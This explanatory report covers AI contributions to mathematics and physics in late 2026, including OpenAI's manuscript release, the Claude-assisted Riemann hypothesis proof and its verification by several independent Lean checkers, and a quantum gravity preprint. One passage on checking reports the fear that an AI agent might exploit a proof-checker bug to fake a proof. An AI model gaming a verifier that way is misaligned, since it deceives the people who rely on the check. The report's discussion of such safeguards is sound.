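The five solutions required more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts, an average of at least $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution in the official run at about $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. Epoch made between two and five attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra did not solve, and all 172 attempts failed. The 3% success rate is therefore a better figure for comparing Astra with other models than the count of five solutions, which shows what Astra can sometimes do.

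Even the 3% is imprecise. If we treat the 68 conjectures as a sample of similar problems, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

The rate probably understates the models' mathematical ability. A model may find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The original proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because a deep known theorem had to be proved from scratch. Bloom also chose from problems that were still open after people using AI had tried them for months, so the easier ones had already been solved.

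### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, produced by an unreleased internal model. Two weeks earlier, it had said the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The manuscripts included claimed results on famous questions, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

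Reports give several different totals, which count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts published on October 6 |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three the next day |
| 706 | "Significant results", according to Understanding AI |
| 372 | Families of related results |

Understanding AI does not explain how it arrived at 706, and the three withdrawals account for only part of the difference from 722. Neither number is suitable for calculating a success rate, because a count of manuscripts could include the same solved problem several times. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

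Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%. This estimate is rough because one family may answer several problems and some contain only partial results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out other correct solutions.

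A selection effect alone cannot explain so many successes. A system with a 0.1% chance on each problem would solve about four out of 4,000. Even if half of the 372 families turned out to be wrong or already known, the success rate would still be more than 40 times that 0.1%. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how hard the 4,000 problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands that its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or ran against expert opinion. If so, some of the 4,000 may be questions that no person had ever tried to answer.

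The published figure for computing has a similar gap. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. This figure appears to describe the successes, and readers cannot tell from it how much computing OpenAI spent on the failures.

It is also uncertain how much the model did alone. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

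### What the checkers found

Engadget also wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. The group's website, AGMAI, supports the second account. It says the group's task is to advise OpenAI on how to release the results, and that members accept no payment and make no decisions for any company.

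The first serious error came to light within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, and that OpenAI withdrew all three. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

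Together these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. Here too, the denominator needed for an error rate is missing, because nobody has published how many manuscripts experts have checked thoroughly. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

About 42% of the main results have Lean versions, and the rest depend on human readers. Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians.

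A Lean proof can show that a problem has been solved even if the argument in the accompanying paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues examined OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs.

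Bloom's list provides a partial check on OpenAI's October release, because he chose the problems beforehand. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through that release. Astra had solved five of the 17 in Epoch's first attempts, which leaves at most 12 for OpenAI's newer model. Solving 12 of the remaining 63 would be well above Astra's 3%, but the two rates are not comparable because OpenAI did not work under Epoch's $300 limit.

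## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians had regarded the hypothesis as one of their most important open problems since long before AI existed, so, as with the conjectures on Bloom's list, nobody could have chosen it as a test after the fact to favor AI.

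### The hypothesis and its reputation

The hypothesis concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a given number. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Mathematicians estimate the count with formulas. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion and is off by only 38,262. The difficulty is proving that the error stays small however far one counts.

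In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. His hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line.

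Each of these zeros contributes to the error in the count of primes up to x, and the contribution of a zero with real part a grows roughly like xᵃ. If every real part is 1/2, the total error grows only slightly faster than √x. When x is a trillion, the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

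The problem was also well known among people who worry about AI. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. The best-known example supports this claim less than one might expect. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a giant computer to prove the hypothesis. His story describes how an extremely capable machine might pursue a harmless-sounding task by terrible means, but it does not imply that any machine able to prove the hypothesis must be that capable.

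Most forecasters expected the problem to stay unsolved for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Tao suggested in October that humans and AI might solve it by 2050. When asked how likely a proof was in the next 40 days, Claude gave a probability of 0.05%.

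Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did better. They gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this was not a serious error.

### Seventeen million lines of code

Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge had tried to produce a written version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he thought it too unreadable to post.

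Alpöge says Claude compiled the note's timeline, which covers about six weeks. It begins on October 6 with the "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz identifies as an announcement by OpenAI. According to HeadTopics, Alpöge and Claude tried various approaches during October, made the decisive advance on November 15 by combining several methods, and reached a more general form of the hypothesis the next day.

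Alpöge announced the proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation for it was false. Anthropic benefits from the publicity either way, which is a reason for caution about any account of how much Claude contributed, but it doesn't affect whether the Lean code is valid.

The length of the code is weak evidence of how difficult the argument is. Anthropic's earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, although mathematicians have had a proof they understand since the 1990s. The ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann proof until someone writes a version for people to read.

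### What the checkers certified

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a checklist for such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the checklist has four tests: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka concludes that the Riemann proof passes all four.

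Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also helped with the checking. MIT's rebuild on an isolated system produced a file byte-for-byte identical to the others. On November 21, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib said in a joint statement, quoted by Mint (2026), that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using Lean to check Claude's work is not circular, because the two programs work in very different ways. Claude is a statistical model that can produce plausible mistakes. Lean translates a proof into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows under fixed rules, regardless of how the step was found.

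The kernel can still have bugs, and AI models have become good at finding them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), mentions two reports on kernel bugs from August alone. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. In his December 3 post *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

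The usual protection is to export the proof as plain data and run several separately written checkers on it, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Exporting also isolates the checkers from any malicious code in the original files. The programs that checked the Riemann proof included these:

| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | Standard checker | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
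| nanoda | Independent program written in Rust | Accepted the proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Part of a long project to verify a Lean checker and its theory | Accepted all modules, after Sutherland raised a computing limit for five of them |
| con-leche | Comes with a formal proof that it is consistent | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche | Accepted the proof |

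Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, so con-leche's check of a proof found with Claude is less independent than it looks. However, the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof.

Mint reports that con-leche and con-ron have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. De Moura says more cautiously that the consistency proof assumes standard set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Con-ron uses a different compiler to reduce that risk.

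Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis itself. He put the probability that something was wrong at "approximately zero". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

A machine check gives stronger assurance than human referees usually can. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then spent more than eleven years having a computer verify it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the machine check came first, and mathematicians are still looking for an argument they can follow.

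### Matching the code to the mathematics

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard shows how easy this mistake is to make with two lines of Lean that compile and appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

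Some mismatches are larger. Buzzard reports that about 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily think that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

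The Riemann hypothesis is unusually safe from this problem. Its statement takes one line in Mathlib, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The Mathlib line states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the function is undefined there, but Lean has to assign it a value. Sutherland also examined whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, a check that would help expose a faulty definition.

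Other theorems need far more preparation before anyone can state them in Lean. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An error in a definition in that code could turn the conjecture into an easier problem.

No trusted formal statement existed for Anthropic's work on VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic formulas that computer scientists study as a counterpart to P versus NP. Roughly, VP contains the formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently, and VNP is a larger class that many believe contains much harder ones. According to Anthropic's paper, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal ones. The claim can be uncertain even if the kernel is completely reliable, because the AI readers might share any misunderstanding held by the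 AI that wrote the statements.

Alpöge published no paper, so there could be no mismatch between code and paper like the one Hansen found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But mathematicians also had no explanation to compare with the code.

### What is new in the proof

Alpöge says his argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. In that setting, the task is to count the solutions to an equation.

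Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3, so the zero has multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if one counts each with its multiplicity. If there are N solutions and the polynomial has multiplicity m at each, then

N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A high multiplicity therefore tightly limits the number of solutions. Finding multiplicity in a polynomial involves differentiating it, and mathematicians had no good equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers.

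According to Alpöge, the proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift imitates one order of multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Some of the preparation came from elsewhere. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists Lean versions of an earlier OpenAI result that rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The step from 7/8 to 1/2 is very large. Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of 10²¹ in the count of primes up to 10²⁴, while the full hypothesis allows only 10¹², a billion times less. But if Mowshowitz is right about the first entry in the timeline, Alpöge and Claude started from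 an idea in OpenAI's October release and did not have to come up with using Stepanov's method on their own.

The theorem is new, but it is harder to judge how new the method is because most of what is known about it comes from Alpöge's note. He has acknowledged that some of his descriptions may need correction. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has published a draft explanation for other mathematicians, who will need an explanation of this kind to tell which ideas are original.

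### A rival proof without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, introduced a different attempt in a blog post, *Hurried Announcement* (2026). It was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, which Vakil described as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years. The draft aims to prove a result for a broader family of functions that includes the ones in Alpöge's theorem.

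Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months and said it was credible and had no major gaps. They had planned to spend another year on it. Masullo said it was not ready to submit or circulate.

According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Vakil added an update about eight hours later. Several people had reported problems in the argument that they had noticed with the help of AI models. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy was right. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

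Masullo's draft is not yet a second proof, but it affects how exceptional the machine's achievement seems. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find a proof like Alpöge's. If Masullo's approach can be repaired, a human was close to finding a different proof. Claude's contribution would then mainly show speed, since it helped to do in six weeks what had taken a person twelve years.

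### What Alpöge steered and what Claude did

By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right full-scale setting to try it in. Claude then supplied many of the surprising steps, including the length of the chain of theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits he has not mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

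Alpöge has conflicting incentives when describing Claude's role. He works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to praise Claude, but he told an interviewer after graduating in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, so he also has a reason to keep the credit for himself. The Lean code can't be used to check his account, because it contains the finished argument and no record of who thought of each step.

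He was also an unusually good partner. He finished top of his class at Harvard, won a prize for young mathematicians and took a doctorate at Princeton. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Nestor Guillen of New York University thought the back-and-forth showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped dispel the idea of a "machine god".

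An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced, as a by-product, a partial result that Freedom Bunker describes as an increase in the share of the function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. By November the pair had Alpöge's strategy, OpenAI's October results and perhaps a better model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. It is therefore impossible to tell which change made the difference.

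Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the computing power involved was also unclear at first. A fair test of autonomy would give the same model the literature available on October 6, without Alpöge's suggestions, and record how often it reached a proof within a fixed budget.

The two Navier–Stokes results make it even harder to assign credit. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for example because the speed at some point becomes infinite. When OpenAI announced its proof in September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof with AI assistance. Critics accused OpenAI of bullying the two men, and OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Understanding AI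 calls stronger than OpenAI's.

Alpöge and Buckmaster had in turn taken the basic idea for their research on fluids from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing solutions that break down. When people and machines at several institutions are close to the same result, the final proof is poor evidence of what any one of them could have done alone.

### What mathematicians make of it

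Conrey called the proof "the biggest thing I think that's ever happened in mathematics". James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, told *Nature* that it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it properly. Alpöge proved the hypothesis for the zeta function and a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended it. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the version he proved now hold without that assumption.

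The strongest criticism is that the proof does not yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Maynard said that basically nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and that mathematicians wanted that explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects harsher reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof does not answer the question of why "at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Conrad found it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand.

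Tao expects the proof to take time to digest, but notes that there is at least a human author to consult. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he accepts the proof as true because the computer checks much more strictly than he does, but that he does not understand it yet.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The institute considers awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, spoke of "historic significance" but said the journey to real understanding would be long and difficult.

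If mathematicians come to understand the proof, it may become more valuable than the theorem. Hector Pasten told *Scientific American* that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". By Hassabis's standard, though, Riemann did the harder part in 1859 when he posed the conjecture.

### Superintelligence or a narrow skill?

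Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. Yudkowsky instead compared the news to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but suggests the process could go further. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything developers can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

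He also argues that the Riemann hypothesis removes a doubt left by earlier successes, which was whether AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. The hypothesis had its reputation before any machine could attempt it. This addresses how the problem was chosen, but not how many attempts were made, and Claude's failure in August shows that at least one attempt was unsuccessful.

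Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, replied by talking about driving and robots. Both require a machine to cope with the physical world, where no proof checker rejects every wrong step. *Understanding AI* similarly raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

LeCun and Yudkowsky could both be right. A system that improves rapidly wherever computers can check its answers might become dangerous without learning to drive, and it would still lack the range of abilities that AGI requires. Their underlying disagreement is about how much important work can be checked as easily and reliably as mathematics. Software often can be, at least in part, but the success of a wedding or a business plan becomes clear only later, and people may disagree about it even then.

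The proof changed some forecasts far more than others. Mowshowitz reports that the probability on a prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which he considers an overreaction. In September, Shane Legg had put the chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028 at 50%. Days after the proof, he said it was more likely than not before 2028. He therefore did not think even minimal AGI had arrived.

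## Discovery claims in physics and biology

On November 25, 2026, five days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. He credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with help on several calculations and proofs, and people on social media soon claimed that Astra had discovered a theory of everything. Dozens of people had confirmed the Riemann proof within about a day by running a program. No program can check a theory of gravity this way, so physicists had to start by reading the 83-page preprint.

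### What the gravity preprint claims

Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. One common way to combine them is to assume a fixed background spacetime and treat small ripples in it as particles, called gravitons. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* explains that this works at low energies, but that more precise calculations produce infinities that nobody can remove.

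*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) does not assume a fixed background. Chandrasekaran starts with a region called a causal diamond. Given two flashes of light, one after the other, the diamond contains every place and time that a signal from the first flash can reach and from which a signal can reach the second. Its boundary consists of light rays, along which Einstein's equations are unusually easy to solve. Chandrasekaran solves them on the boundary first, then applies the rules of quantum mechanics to the quantities that remain free. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by adding up contributions from every possible quantum state of their shared boundary.

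The shape of a diamond depends on the paths of light, which seems to require a known spacetime. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), an atdotde blog post, reports putting this objection to Claude, which replied that the preprint never fixes the shape. Each possible geometry has its own light rays and therefore its own diamond, and the theory treats the position of the boundary as another unknown.

Without a background, the theory also needs its own clock. Chandrasekaran's clock measures how far a light ray travels from near the first flash to the edge where the two halves of the boundary meet. Gravitational waves change the clock's reading, so limiting the reading also limits how much gravitational radiation the diamond can contain. He argues that a diamond with such a limit has only a finite number of independent quantum states. In the two-dimensional model he studies first, the same limit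 allows infinitely many.

As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. The answer is finite if he keeps gravity at its full strength throughout, but infinite if he first expands the calculation in powers of that strength, as physicists often do. A simple integral, which does not come from the preprint, behaves in the same way:

∫₀^∞ dk / [(1 + k)(1 + gk)] = ln(1/g) / (1 − g)

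When g is 0.01, the integral is about 4.65. But the first term of its expansion in g, found by setting g to zero, is the integral of 1/(1 + k), which grows without limit. The example shows that a quantity can be finite even when its expansion is infinite, but physicists still have to establish whether gravity works this way.

Chandrasekaran also says his theory recovers several known results. One is the Bekenstein–Hawking formula for a black hole's entropy, which measures how many microscopic states the black hole could be in. According to the formula, the entropy equals a quarter of the black hole's surface area in Planck units. Another is a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated for large black holes by a different method. Chandrasekaran also derives Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, as a low-energy approximation.

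The theory covers only spacetime without matter, so it is not a theory of everything. Xataka adds that the argument that states exist inside the diamond depends on a step labeled heuristic (plausible but unproved) in a footnote.

### Astra's share of the work

In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran describes a "back and forth collaboration" with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. He does not say which calculations and proofs came out of it. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports on an October talk in which he described an earlier project on black holes. He chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered, while AI agents developed calculations, tried alternative approaches and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same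 way on the preprint, his decisions determined what kind of theory it proposed.

Chandrasekaran is also a researcher at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The company paid for the computing and benefits from the publicity, so an outside record of the sessions would be better evidence of Astra's role than his summary.

On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed quantum gravity as a test of AGI in a conversation with David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing who considers the creation of new explanations central to intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* paraphrases Altman's question as whether GPT would count as AGI if it worked out quantum gravity and explained its thinking. It quotes Deutsch's reply: "I think it would, yes." According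 to a post on X that the article reproduces, Altman used a future "GPT-8" as his example.

The preprint doesn't meet this test, even if its theory turns out to be right. Altman asked about a model that solves the problem, whereas Astra worked with a specialist who had chosen the approach. It is also unclear whether Astra could explain how it reached the theory, since some of the reasoning was Chandrasekaran's. The exchange as reported doesn't specify who would decide whether quantum gravity had been solved, which became the main difficulty in November 2026.

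### The physicists' objections

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London published the most detailed criticism, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), the day after the preprint appeared. He called Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but said that the preprint "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim works on a rival theory, so he has the knowledge to judge the preprint but also a reason to be hard on it.

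Oppenheim thinks the classical part, solving Einstein's equations on the light rays, looks sound, but he has doubts about the next step, applying quantum mechanics. There is more than one way to solve the equations beforehand, and he expects different ways to lead to different quantum theories. Applying quantum mechanics before solving the equations may give yet another theory, and he says Chandrasekaran does not check whether it does.

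He also disputes two of the known results. He says the entropy calculation relies on an older mathematical argument and on the claim that a diamond has finitely many states, rather than counting a black hole's microscopic states. He considers the proof of that claim circular. He also says that the derivation of Einstein's equations relies on a Hamiltonian (the operator that governs how a quantum system changes over time) that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

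If Oppenheim is right about the Hamiltonian, another of the preprint's main claims is in trouble as well. Chandrasekaran says that the sums used to join diamonds always converge, meaning that they add up to a finite total. According to Claude's summary on atdotde, his argument uses a standard inequality. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. Let aᵢ be the amplitude for going from the starting state to an intermediate state i, and bᵢ the amplitude for going from there to the final state. If probabilities always add up to 1, then Σ|aᵢ|² = 1 and Σ|bᵢ|² = 1. Since |aᵢbᵢ| is never more than half of |aᵢ|² + |bᵢ|²,

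Σ|aᵢbᵢ| ≤ ½(1 + 1) = 1

This is true of any quantum theory in which probabilities add up properly over time. The convergence therefore depends on the rule for change over time, which Oppenheim says is missing.

Careful reading should be able to settle at least one disagreement. A theory of gravity must give the same physical predictions however one labels the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies his axioms. According to Chandrasekaran, an appendix shows that his version of general relativity satisfies them.

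To look for further problems, Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against each one. The agents listed 21 and concluded that Chandrasekaran had solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and not mentioned the other seven. Oppenheim agrees with the overall verdict but has not checked every detail. The atdotde post also relied largely on Claude, remarked that nobody has time to read papers anymore, and concluded that important issues remained. The breakthrough test depends on expert judgement, but two of the first people to publish an assessment used Claude, a competitor of the model they were judging, for much of the reading.

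Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, was harsher, calling the preprint "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). When a reader objected that it seemed clearly written, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims about quantum gravity and none had worked out. That record is a good reason to expect this one to fail too, but his answer does not identify a mistake in the preprint and would apply equally to a correct theory.

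Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* also reports a milder reaction from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri. He said the preprint contained work that would once have taken years, and that without AI it would have attracted less excitement and less fierce criticism.

Some results in theoretical physics are much easier to check. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues had been unable to prove a conjecture about them. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand. They could do this because the question had a definite answer within a theory that physicists already accept.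 Chandrasekaran is proposing a new theory, so even correct calculations would not show whether it describes nature.

### From consistency to experiment

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the preprint, points out that a mathematically consistent theory can describe a universe that is not ours. It also distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity took years to gain every kind of support in the table below.

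| Kind of support | General relativity | Gravity preprint, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Accepted | Disputed |
| Agreement with known results | Mercury's orbit, 1915 | Claimed for earlier theoretical results, partly disputed |
| New prediction | Bending of starlight by the Sun | None that anyone can measure yet |
| Experimental confirmation | Eclipse of 1919 and later tests | None |

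Even in physics, a computer can help check whether a theory is consistent, but it cannot check whether the theory is about the right thing. OpenAI also released a 1,147-page manuscript on the theories behind the forces between particles. Outside reviewers of one part mainly checked whether its Lean code matched its written claims. OpenAI described another part as proving the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit objects in his post that this construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. If he is right, the mathematics could be flawless and still not support OpenAI's description.

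Agreement with a known result can also be weaker evidence when that result is itself theoretical. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and for decades astronomers could not explain about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein obtained the right number in November 1915 without adjusting his theory to fit, so his theory agreed with an observation. Nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole, so when Chandrasekaran recovers the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, his theory agrees with other theories. String theorists and researchers in loop quantum gravity have derived the same formula for at least some black holes, so deriving it does little to show which approach is right.

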